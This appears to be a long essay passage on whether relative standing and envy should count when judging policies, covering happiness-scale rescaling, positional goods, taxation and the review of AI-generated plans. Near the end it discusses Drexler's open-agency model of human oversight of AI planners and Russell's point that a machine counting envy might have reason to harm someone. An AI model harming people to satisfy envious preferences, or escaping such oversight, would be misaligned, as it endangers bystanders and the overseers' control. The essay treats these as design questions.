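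### How much rescaling is plausible?

Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans directly whether their own scale had changed in five years. Of these, 42% said the best possible life had become better, 38% said it was the same, and 20% said it had become worse. The question gave the example of an income that had to rise from $200,000 to $250,000, which may have nudged people towards "better". Half saw no change in the worst possible life, and more people thought it had become worse (32%) than better (18%). This does not fit well with the shifting version, in which the bottom of the scale rises along with the top.

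Kaiser (2022), in *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports*, corrected British satisfaction ratings with a related method. He used people's reports of whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year earlier, which give the direction of a change but not its size. Events usually moved people's use of the scale in the same direction as their satisfaction, and unemployment and widowhood moved it a lot. Yet the corrections were generally too small to reverse an estimate or change whether it was statistically significant.

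This is reassuring for research on single events, but it doesn't rule out a large effect over decades. In the shifting version, the American scale moves by about 0.12 points a year. A researcher studying the effect of losing a job could ignore that, but over 45 years it adds up to 5.6 points.

The full American rise is still hard to believe. In the shifting version, satisfaction gains 6.1 points while output per person grows by almost one log unit. In Gallup's data, a difference of one log unit goes with a difference of about 0.40 points between people in the same country and 0.75 points between countries. Americans also became healthier and better educated, but the 0.75 already includes the better health and education of people in rich countries. Rich people and rich countries may also rate more strictly, which would make both figures too small. If they don't, most of the rebuilt rise must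 come from memory. Prati and Senik call both the reported and the rebuilt series implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between, but they don't try to measure how much each process contributes.

But even slight rescaling could hide a real gain. If a shared gain raised satisfaction as much as a private one, by 0.40 points per log unit, growth would have added about 0.4 points to Americans' satisfaction over those 45 years. Their ratings would still have stayed flat if people had rated more strictly by less than 0.01 points each year. The flat American trend is therefore weak evidence that *a* is near zero.

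Easterlin's side replies that ratings don't have to stay flat, since they rose in most countries. They can also fall, as in O'Connor's example of Nigeria, where income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 but average life satisfaction declined. O'Connor also cites Easterlin's view that people compare and adapt less in matters such as family and health, so improvements there are more likely to last.

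Easterlin finds that full employment and safety nets improve people's ratings. This is a good argument against the idea that people rate more strictly after every improvement, because stricter rating would have hidden those benefits too. It is a weaker argument against the idea that people rate more strictly specifically as material living standards rise. In that case, the ratings would hide what people gain from growth but still show the effects of losing a job or a pension.

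### What the top of the ladder means to people

The wording of the Cantril ladder makes this narrower kind of rescaling more plausible. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to one of five versions of the question. One group saw the original, a second saw it without the ladder, and a third saw it without the ladder or the words "bottom" and "top". For the last two groups, the highest score stood for the happiest life or the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one. Participants then described in their own words what the highest score meant to them.

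With the original question, 17.3% of the words people wrote concerned power or money. The share fell to about 11% without the ladder, 7% without "bottom" and "top", and 5% when the question asked about the most harmonious life. People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich, while those who didn't wrote more about financial security, health and family. Ladder scores also correlated more strongly with people's sense of their social status than scores on the other versions did.

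Fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder wanted to be on its top step, although the question defines that step as the best possible life for them. On average they wanted to be at 8.4, compared with 8.9 without the ladder. Many apparently took the top step to mean great wealth or power, which they did not want.

If the top step suggests wealth, the standard it represents will tend to rise as the rich get richer. The wording may affect memory too, since someone who has just thought about wealth is quite likely to recall her income when asked where she stood five years ago, a mistake that would undermine the American series. The wording may also explain some of the strong link between ladder scores and income rank. O'Connor adds that sensitivity to wealth could make the ladder overstate the long-run link between growth and happiness, which would make the weak link in Gallup's data more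 telling.

The wording is only part of the explanation, because most of the words people wrote had nothing to do with power or money, and the difference between the versions with and without the ladder was modest. The study covered only Britain. Ordinary life satisfaction questions, which mention no ladder, may be less affected, but people still have to decide what a 10 means. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews about how people arrive at their ratings to examine the usual assumption that a score means the same thing at different times.

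### Forecasts that ratings can't confirm

Someone who predicts that a richer society will feel better makes the prediction on today's scale. If people come to rate their feelings more strictly, the prediction may be right even if ratings never rise. Suppose people are at 7 now, and doubling every income will bring them to 7.7 on today's scale. If each point comes to stand for a tenth more good feeling in the meantime, they will report 7 again, and a researcher who compares the two surveys will wrongly conclude that the forecaster overlooked everyone else's raise.

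People in East Germany may have come to rate more strictly. In 1991 they expected to be at 7.31 five years later, but they then reported 6.38. If life in the West had stretched their scale by about 15%, the average forecast would have been correct. Nobody knows whether it did, and lost jobs and disappointed hopes are at least as likely an explanation. But a gap between forecasts and later ratings doesn't by itself prove that people misjudged how they would feel.

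Rescaling can hide harm too. If Ukrainians' ratings stayed level through a war, ratings might also stay level after a policy that made everyone's life worse. If the treadmill reading is right, people would soon adjust and little harm would remain.

### Measures that depend less on the scale

People can report how they feel at a given moment without picturing the best possible life. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, whom Prati and Senik quote, argued that people's actual experience could improve while their overall rating of life stayed the same. Surveys of momentary feeling could detect that improvement.

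When asked "How happy are you right now, from 0 to 10?", people can change what they count as a 10, so it is safer to ask whether they laughed or how long they were in pain. Researchers also have to ask at the time of the experience. *Accounting for interpersonal and intrapersonal variability when comparing retrospective assessment data* (2022) notes that people's later summaries of a period often have higher scores than the average of their reports during it, and that people may summarise in different ways.

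Health statistics are firmer evidence, and life expectancy doesn't depend on people's standards at all. In America it rose from about 70 to 78 years over the period of the rebuilt series, though longer lives aren't necessarily happier. Figures for anxiety and depression come closer to how people feel, and in the pandemic they showed a problem that life ratings missed. But they still depend on people describing their symptoms, which people may become more willing to do. The American series stops in 2008, and Prati and Senik warn that it may miss a later decline in mental health.

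Behaviour provides another check, since people tend to leave situations they dislike. In the German panel, a rise in rebuilt satisfaction predicted marriages and births in the following year better than a rise in ratings did, and both predicted about equally well who would leave unemployment. But people also act on what they expect, and they can only choose among the options they have. An unhappy worker may stay in a job because there is no other. Competition for positional goods also makes behaviour misleading, since parents who work longer hours to bid for a flat near a good school may all end up worse off.

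## Whether relative standing should count in judging a plan

Even with perfect measures of satisfaction, a reviewer could learn only how much people will mind their place in a changed society, not whether to count that against the plan. A housing official may correctly predict that some residents will be upset when a family of another religion moves in next door, and still give their distress no weight in deciding where the family may live.

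Weinzierl (2016), in *A Welfarist Role for Nonwelfarist Rules*, gives an example in which counting relative standing changes the verdict on a policy. The policy would raise one person's money from $5,000 to $6,000 and another's from $10,000 to $16,000. But the poorer person minds being so far behind, so his well-being falls from 120 to 110 while the richer person's rises from 160 to 166, and the total drops from 280 to 276. If envy has no effect, the total rises slightly. Two reviewers could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about the policy because only one thinks the pain of envy should count.

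The total falls because the poorer person suffers from the wider gap while the richer one gains nothing from being further ahead. In the comparison equation, if each compares himself with the other, the richer person's gain in standing equals the poorer person's loss. The poorer person is still worse off overall if b is more than about 0.63 times a, but the total rises whatever b is. A reviewer who adds up well-being would then reach the same verdict with or without comparison. Counting comparison matters if people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, or if the reviewer gives extra weight to whoever has less.

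Both reviewers value an equal percentage gain for everyone at a, so their disagreement matters mainly for plans that benefit some people more than others.

### The case for counting every loss

If a plan is good or bad because of what it does to people's well-being, the source of a loss of well-being shouldn't matter. The philosopher Eric Rakowski, whom Weinzierl quotes, argues that utilitarianism contradicts its own motivating idea if it leaves out people's preferences about one another. R. M. Hare took a more practical view, accepting that people have called envy a sin but holding that moral reasoning has to deal with its existence. Unless there are good arguments for an inequality, removing it is likely to work better than preaching against envy.

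Frank's analogy between positional spending and pollution supports this view. A factory should pay for the damage its smoke does, regardless of whether its neighbours ought to be less sensitive to smoke.

There is a good argument against counting hurt pride when judging a plan. Envy, unlike the damage smoke does to lungs, hurts only because of how the envious person sees things. Residents who dislike their new neighbours' religion are also distressed, and few people would tax the religion for it. But this argument doesn't apply to much of the harm that Frank describes. For example, a family outbid for a flat near a good school loses the flat however it feels about the people who outbid it.

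Other critics doubt that policy can reduce the pain. Robert Nozick thought that people who could no longer envy one another's incomes would find something else to envy. Kim (2022) similarly warns in *Is luxury tax justifiable?* that a tax on one status good may push people into competing over another, possibly more wasteful one. Kim also points out that rich people's spending on luxuries pays for new products that later reach almost everyone, as happened with indoor toilets. These are reasons to check whether a particular policy would work, but they don't show that the pain should count for nothing.

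### Harsanyi's and Dworkin's exclusions

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian, but he wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, including those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, from the calculation of social utility. He thought that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. In his view, someone who feels envy or malice remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality should not count in deciding what is good for society.

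Harsanyi's argument is convincing about sadism. If a man enjoys watching his neighbour suffer, a plan shouldn't get credit for his enjoyment. But an envious person also suffers, and goodwill towards him would normally include wanting his suffering to end, which needn't hurt anybody. A company that stops posting everyone's bonus on the canteen wall spares the lowest-paid some misery without taking any money from the highest-paid. The argument shows why nobody has a duty to satisfy a wish to do harm, but it's less clear why it should make the envious person's pain irrelevant.

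Excluding envy also fits awkwardly with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. He allowed corrections for preferences based on false beliefs or careless reasoning, but a well-informed and careful person can still be envious. Harsanyi therefore needed a separate moral reason to exclude envy, and he found it in goodwill.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. If a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, some residents who never swim may support the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their support is double counting, since each swimmer then benefits from both his own preference and someone else's approval of him. Counting prejudiced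 preferences is worse, because people then get less merely because others despise them.

H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody's preference counts twice in such a vote. The swimmers and their admirers each have one preference, and leaving out the admirers would count them less than once. Dworkin's distinction is also hard to apply to relative standing. Wanting the flat near the good school is a personal preference, and wanting one's neighbours to be poor is an external one, but wanting to earn more than one's brother-in-law is about both people. Dworkin himself accepted that the two kinds of preference are often mixed.

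Weinzierl offers an argument for ignoring envy that even someone who cares only about well-being could accept. Nobody can trace all the effects of a policy. If governments that accommodate envy tend to make people trust one another less a generation later, a society may have learned to disapprove of envy without being able to say exactly why. A rule against accommodating envy would then protect well-being better than a calculation that includes only measurable effects.

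Weinzierl tested whether the public thinks along these lines by showing his example to about 750 Americans in an online survey, each of whom saw one of seven versions. In the basic version, 54% preferred the richer but more unequal situation, even though they had read that it had lower total well-being. The share was 63% when the text named envy as the cause. Libertarians were less likely than others to move towards the more equal situation when they learned how the two people felt.

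The results fit Weinzierl's argument but don't give it much support. The difference between 54% and 63% was only weakly significant. Support for the unequal situation dropped to 41% when respondents had to approve a policy to bring it about, so many people seem to have been reacting to government intervention in general. Some may not have believed that a man with an extra $1,000 was worse off. Even a firm majority against counting envy wouldn't show that envy lowers trust, which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

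### Envy, resentment and respect

Harsanyi put resentment on the same list as envy, but many philosophers separate them. John Rawls defined envy as a hostility so strong that we would take away other people's greater benefits even if we had to lose something ourselves. He saw resentment as a complaint about injustice, which can be legitimate. Glod, in *Envy and Inequality*, reports that the sociologist Helmut Schoeck drew similar distinctions, separating malicious envy from indignation at wrongdoing and from emulation, the desire to raise oneself without bringing anyone down.

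Rawls's definition suggests testing whether the person would still want the other to lose if it brought her no benefit. The woman who wants the flat near the school would pass, since her only objection to her neighbours' money is that they can outbid her with it. But the test can give the wrong result. A nurse who earns less than a male colleague for the same work may prefer that neither of them gets this year's bonus if the alternative is that only he does. She would give something up to stop him getting it, but her complaint is about how the hospital treats her, not about his good fortune.

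Rawls thought envy was sometimes excusable. In *A Theory of Justice*, he first has people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it and without feeling envy. He then asks whether a society built on those principles would provoke so much envy that it became unstable. He thought hostile envy was most likely among people who doubt their own worth, who often see the difference between themselves and others in humiliating circumstances, and who have no constructive way to improve their position. He wrote that an inequality can be so great "as to wound" a person's self-respect, and that nobody can then reasonably ask that person to overcome the envy (quoted in Cass, 2023, *Positional Goods and Social Equality*).

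Reviewers can use these conditions because a plan can affect each of them. Two plans might leave the same income gap, but one sends poor children to separate schools with shabbier buildings while the other puts rich and poor children in the same classrooms. The gap would be more humiliating under the first plan, though mixed classrooms could make the gap easier to see.

Thomas Nagel accepts that inequalities of status cause a good deal of pain, but he doesn't think a decent society should weigh the unhappiness of unsuccessful contenders against its support for what is best. An orchestra that appoints the best violinist disappoints the other candidates, but that isn't a reason to choose by lot. Rawls could agree, since losing an audition rarely leaves someone without self-respect. The economist Marc Fleurbaey is more willing to count relative position. He sees nothing pathological in people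 who resent a low place in the distribution because they think it undermines their dignity.

Tyssedal gives a reason to doubt that the wish for status and the sense of fairness are wholly separate. Over evolutionary time, people who got good terms when they cooperated did better, which would have strengthened both concern for relative position and the inclination to share equally. If so, a complaint about pay may come from both motives, and a reviewer who dismisses it as envy may also be dismissing a fair objection.

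### Reasons that don't depend on anyone's feelings

Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a respectable labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The economist Amartya Sen built on this example in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983). A person either can or can't appear in public without shame, so losing that ability is an absolute loss. But the amount of money it takes depends on what other people have. Sen concluded that poverty can be relative in income and still absolute in what people are able to do.

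Suppose a labourer earns $10,000 and spends $3,000 on things he needs to take part in ordinary life, such as presentable clothes and a phone. He has $7,000 left. If all incomes double and the cost of taking part doubles too, he has $14,000 left. But if his income doubles while everyone else's rises fivefold, and the cost of taking part rises with theirs, he has to spend $15,000 and has only $5,000 left. The unequal gain has made him materially worse off, even if he has never envied anybody. The cost of taking part won't always rise that fast, since some things, such as phones, have become much cheaper.

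Sen's argument therefore supports discounting part of a shared gain, but not all of it. The labourer spends $3,000 more on taking part in society without improving his place in it, but he can use the extra $7,000 as he likes.

Cass extends the argument beyond shame. If a society excluded poor people as friends, colleagues or marriage partners, this would be objectionable even if poor people had stopped noticing it. Officials and employers may also refuse to take them seriously. Cass mentions a woman who wore designer clothes to a welfare office and apparently got the payments of a neighbour's granddaughter restored after the office had turned the neighbour away. Spending on status that looks wasteful can be necessary to get a hearing.

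Philosophers whose main concern is such exclusion and domination are called relational egalitarians. They think equality is more about people treating one another as equals than about everyone having the same amount. Elizabeth Anderson, who helped establish the view in 1999, opposes redistribution based on envy because she thinks it tells envious people that they really are inferior. But she would object if a few families owned all the housing and controlled all the jobs in a town, so that everyone else had to stay on good terms with them. She would still object if wages rose or if the tenants said in a survey that they were satisfied.

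Cass holds that citizenship status is positional in a stricter way than education is. The link between a better degree and a better job depends on how employers hire, and a country can weaken it, for example by stopping employers from favouring qualifications the job doesn't require or by creating more good jobs. But being an equal citizen means not ranking below others, so increasing everyone's votes in the same proportion wouldn't make second-class citizens equal. A plan that makes everyone richer may therefore do nothing for people whose problem is low status, and this is a failing whether or not they compare themselves with anyone.

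### The levelling-down objection

If equality is good, taking things from the people who have most and throwing them away seems to be one way to improve a society. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, examines this problem by imagining a natural disaster that destroys the extra resources of everyone who was better off, leaving them as badly off as the rest. The disaster benefits nobody, but anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that it was in one way a change for the better. They must also say that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement in a world where others are already blind. Many people find this absurd.

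Egalitarians can reply that they also care about well-being, so they needn't want anyone to cause such a disaster. Parfit points out that this doesn't answer the objection that nothing about the result would be good. People who object to inequality only when somebody has treated others unfairly can avoid the problem, because a disaster involves no unfair treatment. People who object to inequality's effects, such as damaged self-respect or some people's power over others, can avoid it too.

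The arguments from shame and domination are about effects, so Parfit's objection doesn't refute them. It also doesn't strictly apply to a reviewer who counts envy as a loss. Reversing Weinzierl's policy would destroy $7,000 but raise the poorer man's well-being by 10 points, so it would be better for somebody. People who still find it repellent must think his gain is of the wrong sort, which is Harsanyi's view.

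Levelling down is easier to defend when the good is positional. Brighouse and Swift gave the reason in the case of education, and *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004) summarises it. If rich families can no longer buy private exam coaching, other children gain a better chance of a university place, even though nobody gives them any coaching.

Christopher Freiman argues in *Priority and Position* that Brighouse and Swift's argument doesn't give a robust reason to level down. As Cass describes Freiman's argument, unequal education may lead to new industries, which create more and better jobs for people with less education. Coaching may also teach something useful. Brighouse and Swift's argument is fairly strong at any one time, because the number of university places or good jobs is then nearly fixed. Over 20 years, a country may be able to create enough new places and jobs that limiting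 the education of the best-educated would hurt everybody. A reviewer needs to know how soon the plan could add them before deciding between the two arguments.

### When the disagreement barely affects taxes

In some cases, a government would choose almost the same policy whether or not it counted people's concern with relative standing. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2018), in *Paternalism against Veblen*, compare the best income taxes for two governments. One respects everything people want, including their wish to consume more than others, while the other, which they call paternalist, gives that wish no weight. The rules for setting marginal tax rates (the tax on an extra dollar of income) are often very similar and in several cases identical. In simulations, tax levels and overall redistribution were often similar too.

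The reason is easiest to see in a simplified country of identical people who compare themselves with the national average. Each person works for a private gain worth a + b per log unit, but everyone ends up with a shared gain, which the government that respects their preferences values at a. The paternalist government also values it at a, because it never gave standing any value. Both governments want people to decide how much to work as if the reward were only a, the first because pursuing standing harms others and the second because it considers that ambition mistaken. A marginal tax of b/(a + b) would achieve this if the government returned the revenue to the public. With a and b both at 0.20, the tax would be 50%.

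The 50% figure illustrates the logic and isn't a recommendation, since the estimates of b are too uncertain and real taxes have other purposes. The match also depends on the assumptions. An earlier version, Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2014), gives two cases in which the formulas are the same. Either everyone cares equally about standing and compares with the average, or people compare only with others of their own type. Even then, some differences remain once the governments must use imperfect tools.

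Suppose instead that half the population cares about standing and the other half doesn't. The respectful government would tax the spending of both halves, because anyone's new car can hurt the people who care. The paternalist government would want to discourage only the spending of the people who care, since the others are making no mistake.

The two governments also set different taxes when people compare themselves with foreigners, as Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2021) show in *Positional Preferences and Efficiency in a Dynamic Economy*. If people give equal weight to comparisons with foreigners and with fellow citizens, only half of the harm to their standing comes from fellow citizens. In the simplified country, a national government that respects people's preferences would then set the tax at 25%, while the paternalist one would keep it at 50%.

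Even if they set similar taxes, the two governments would still disagree about Weinzierl's policy, where the poorer man's envy determines whether the total rises or falls. People may also dislike inequality for reasons unrelated to their own status. *Optimal Taxation and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2023) finds that respecting such preferences can substantially raise marginal tax rates, including the top rates.

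### Russell on machines, envy and pride

The computer scientist Stuart Russell met the same problem in designing machines that serve people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates this principle along with two others: the machine should start out uncertain about what people prefer, and it should learn this ultimately from their behaviour. Taken literally, the objective includes satisfying a person's preference for seeing a neighbour fail.

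Russell uses two people, Alice and Bob, to show why this matters. Call their own well-being, apart from any feelings about each other, A and B. Alice may care about Bob (c), envy him when he is ahead (e) and take pride in being ahead of him (p). In simplified notation, her overall happiness is

A + c × B − e × (B − A) + p × (A − B)

which is the same as (1 + e + p) × A + (c − e − p) × B. If c is 0.2 and e and p together are 0.3, Bob's well-being enters Alice's happiness with a weight of −0.1. She becomes happier when he becomes worse off, although she bears him no ill will. Mathematically, then, envy and pride work much like sadism.

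Russell agrees with Harsanyi about sadism and thinks designers can reasonably build machines that ignore it. Envy and pride are much more common, so leaving them out would override far more of what people want. But it is often easier to make Bob worse off than to make Alice better off, and a machine that fully counted Alice's envy of Bob would sometimes have a reason to harm him.

If a machine removed only the negative weight on Bob, it would create a different problem. Alice's own well-being would still count 1.3 times because she cares so much about being ahead, so the most competitive people would get the most help. To ignore envy and pride consistently, the machine would have to set e and p to zero in both places, leaving A + 0.2 × B.

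A machine judging a plan would also have to distinguish envy from practical need, which can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who works weekends to earn more than the neighbours may want to feel superior, or may need to outbid them for the flat near the school. If the machine classified that need as envy, it would discount a parent's reasonable concern for a child. The opposite error would help people look down on each other.

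### Institutions that change what people aspire to

A plan can change the standards behind people's reactions to it. Berggren (2026), in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, models this with two older ideas. The first, from the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, amounts to the hedonic treadmill. The second is the economist Frank Knight's view that a good life consists partly in learning to want better and more demanding things, not only in getting what one already wants.

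People in Berggren's model put effort into widening their outlook and refining their standards. This development is valuable in itself, but it also raises the standard by which they judge their lives. If the model gives it any positive value, the best path is continued growth with rising expectations, and people on that path may report less satisfaction than they otherwise would. An education system could therefore improve people's lives but look harmful in a happiness survey. Under rescaling, the graduates would feel as good as before but rate their lives more strictly, whereas in Berggren's model they may actually be less content even though their lives are better.

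The conclusion depends on refined wants being valuable, which can't be proved from the model. John Stuart Mill made the same judgement when he wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Someone who thinks that only felt satisfaction matters will reject this judgement and count any discontent a school causes as a harm.

That person would find it harder to accept the opposite case, in which a government raises satisfaction by teaching poor children to expect very little, which would count as a success in the survey. But Berggren's argument can also be abused, because the designers of an unpopular plan could blame any fall in satisfaction on higher standards. Berggren recommends measuring how expectations change and adding indicators of meaning and personal growth. These could show whether people's standards had risen. If they had, researchers could ask the graduates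 of a demanding school whether they would send their own children there.

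## How reviewers can weigh relative and absolute gains in AI-made plans

A reviewer who has decided which losses should count still has to judge actual plans, and AI systems can write plans much faster than people can read them. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work between people and several AI systems, instead of having a single AI agent both make plans and act on them. Some systems write many different proposals, others criticise them, and people decide which to adopt. Further systems then carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets and deadlines.

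Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this to how human organisations send spacecraft to the Moon. No one person understands the whole project, but planners offer alternatives, managers choose between them, and plans change as results come in. He thinks the arrangement would work even with AI systems far more capable than people, because nobody would have to trust any single system completely.

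This approach depends on people choosing well. A commenter under Drexler's post pointed out that picking one proposal out of four billion gives only about 32 bits of information about what people want, while each proposal may take thousands of bytes to describe. The commenter would rather have people repeatedly compare two proposals at a time, so that their answers shape later ones.

Neither method would help with relative standing if every proposal described only what "you" will gain. Feedback could make this problem worse, because if people prefer plans that sound like private gains, systems that learn from their choices will learn to write plans that way. The systems that criticise proposals could correct this by stating, next to each benefit, who else would receive it.

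### Would abundance end the fight over shares?

In a 2018 talk and a 2024 article, both titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler also argues that AI could make people less inclined to fight over who gets what. A Pareto-preferred change leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In a "Paretotopian" outcome, almost everyone in the world is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

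He starts with two actors, such as two countries, that divide a fixed amount of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but 90% of the new total is still much more attractive than 50%. If the total could grow a thousandfold, he argues, an actor judging from today's position would see little difference between 50% and 90%. Securing the growth would matter far more, and a fight over shares would put it at risk.

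A hypothetical example shows how concern for standing affects this argument. Two actors each have half of the current total. Actor A can accept half of the larger total or try to seize 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the total doesn't grow and both keep what they have. The table gives the highest risk of failure at which the attempt would still be worthwhile for A, if A's well-being follows the comparison equation and A compares itself with the other actor.

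| Weights | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.40, b = 0 | 59% | 8% |
| a = 0.20, b = 0.20 | 87% | 29% |
| a = 0.05, b = 0.35 | 98% | 70% |

In the first row, abundance makes A far more cautious, as Drexler says. In the last row, A would still gamble at worse than even odds. If A cared only about standing, any chance of success would justify the attempt, because equal sharing would not improve its standing. Governments and companies may not weigh standing as people in surveys do, so these percentages only illustrate the logic. Failure could also be much worse than the calculation assumes. Drexler mentions global destruction, which an actor focused on standing has as much reason to avoid as any other. The more people care about standing, the more his case depends on the danger of conflict rather than on abundance.

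Drexler accepts that concern for status limits the argument. He replies that everyone could have a high standard of living even if wealth were very unequal. That is true, but it addresses need and not relative standing. He considers the wish for power over others a more serious problem. Two of his other points help more, because they concern goods that lose little value when everyone has them. People can have enough of some things, and everyone can use the same information at once.

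Drexler relies on people judging the future from today's position, the habit that Easterlin blames for mistaken forecasts. In a footnote, he describes someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. A logarithmic formula treats the step to $200,000 as equal to the step from $100 million to $200 million, but most people would care much more about the first. Misjudging the future in this way would be useful here, because people who overestimate how satisfied they will be with half are more likely to settle for it. But they might want to renegotiate once they are used to being rich.

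Drexler stresses that his argument requires, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion. About 17 successive increases of 50% would also multiply a total by 1,000, but if the actors bargained over each increase separately and looked no further ahead, every decision would fall in the first column of the table.

### Trammell and Patel against Thompson

Unlike most people, the two actors in the calculation start out equal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argue that full automation would make people's shares far more unequal. Until now, machines have needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as rich people accumulated more capital (machines, buildings and other productive property), each extra piece earned less and wages rose. If AI and robots could do all the work, this limit on inequality would disappear,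 and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But poorer Americans hold their wealth largely in their homes, which automation won't make more productive, and the coefficient for ownership of publicly traded shares is probably well above 0.9. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

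In practice the rich save more and earn higher returns, so Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up, because those countries have so far grown by putting underused labour to better use. They conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality.

In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery replies that if robots can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. He doubts that today's property laws would survive this change, or that people would still control machines that capable. He also expects new work to appear, as it did when machines replaced most farm workers, and expects people to keep wanting human artists, performers and lovers however good the machines become.

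Thompson grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and took his first flight at about ten. He felt it gave him some status, because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He thinks technology has made nearly everyone richer but has also given them more people to compare themselves with, so they feel worse off. He reads Trammell and Patel as fearing that people whose every need is met will still be unhappy because someone else has more. He replies that if people still feel jealous amid abundance, they will also still want one another's company and work.

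Thompson's first argument is in tension with this one. If people care about how they compare, meeting everyone's material needs may not satisfy them. He also credits Trammell and Patel with a concern they hardly mention. They want "real power" to be widely shared, and they discuss the worry that an elite with a robotic army could rule without popular support. This would be dangerous even if nobody envied anybody. The two sides also disagree less about work than they seem to. In a note added on 9 January 2026, Trammell and Patel explain that people might still work under full automation, possibly for very high wages. By "full automation" they mean only that production would no longer need people.

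Suppose automation multiplies the incomes of 99% of people by ten and those of the richest 1% by a thousand. If everyone compares themselves with the country's average log income, the elite's extra gain barely raises that average, so a typical person gains 2.30 × a and loses only about 0.05 × b. If only rank matters in the comparison, the elite's extra gain makes no difference. But if social media make the elite half of a typical person's reference group, she gains 2.30 × a and loses 2.30 × b, so she ends up less satisfied whenever b is larger than a. A reviewer who knows the Gini coefficient but not the reference group therefore can't tell whether a typical person will end up more or less satisfied. Thompson supports his claim about social media mainly with his own experience, although the Norwegian tax websites also suggest that making other people's incomes visible matters.

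### A procedure for reviewing a plan

The procedure below is an inference from the evidence on social comparison, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose an AI system proposes to double every income in a country within ten years, open clinics staffed by robots and give every child an AI tutor.

1. List each promised gain separately. The money, the clinics and the tutors need their own entries because comparison affects them differently.
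2. Write down who receives each gain, and when. Clinics that open in cities first are a private gain until the villages get theirs.
3. Judge how positional each gain is, starting from the ranking of goods by how well they survive sharing. The clinics' cures keep their value when everyone has them, but any advantage the tutors give in a competitive exam doesn't.
4. Name the likely reference groups, and include at least one alternative. People may compare their incomes with those of colleagues now and with those of strangers online in ten years, especially if the plan itself changes what they see.
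5. Predict feelings, ratings and social relations separately. The clinics could spare people a great deal of pain without moving them up the Cantril ladder. Social relations include shame, respect and whether some people will depend on others' goodwill, none of which an average rating can show.
6. Vary the comparison weight. Keep a + b at the value of a private gain, and let b run from zero to the whole amount.
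7. Report where the verdict changes. "This plan is better if b is below 0.18" is more useful than a single score based on a guess about b.

In an open agency, AI systems could do much of this work, preferably systems that had no part in writing the plan. People would still have to decide what counts. Reviewers who disagree about whether envy should weigh against a plan can do the sixth step twice, once with hurt pride included and once without, and see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

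### Three plans compared

Plan A quadruples every income in the country. Plan B leaves incomes unchanged but gives everyone a non-positional gain, such as better sleep or less pain, worth 0.30 points on the ladder. For scale, Oparina and colleagues found that people whose health keeps them from ordinary activities rate their lives about 0.50 points lower than others with the same income.

Suppose a + b is 0.40. Plan A quadruples everyone's income, which raises the logarithm of each income by 1.39. Because everyone's income rises in the same proportion, the gain is only 1.39 × a, or 1.39 × (0.40 − b), which is more than 0.30 only if b is below about 0.18. A reviewer who imagines Plan A as a private gain will instead expect about 0.55 points and choose it easily.

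Plan C quadruples the incomes of half the people and doubles those of the other half, which raises the national average of log income by 1.04. If everyone compares themselves with that average, people whose incomes double gain 0.69 × a from the higher income and lose 0.35 × b from falling relative to the average. The model predicts that they will be less satisfied than before if b is more than twice a, or above about 0.27 here.

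| Comparison weight b | Plan A, everyone | Plan B, everyone | Plan C, income doubles | Plan C, income quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

The existing estimates of b fall on both sides of 0.18. Scaled to a total of 0.40, the Norwegian tax records imply that b is at least 0.09, so either plan could be better. The choices of Harvard staff and students between imaginary incomes suggest about 0.13, which favors Plan A. American regressions on own income and the group's income suggest about 0.25, and the German and Australian ones nearly 0.40, which favors Plan B. No one knows b precisely enough for a reviewer to justify a confident preference for either plan.

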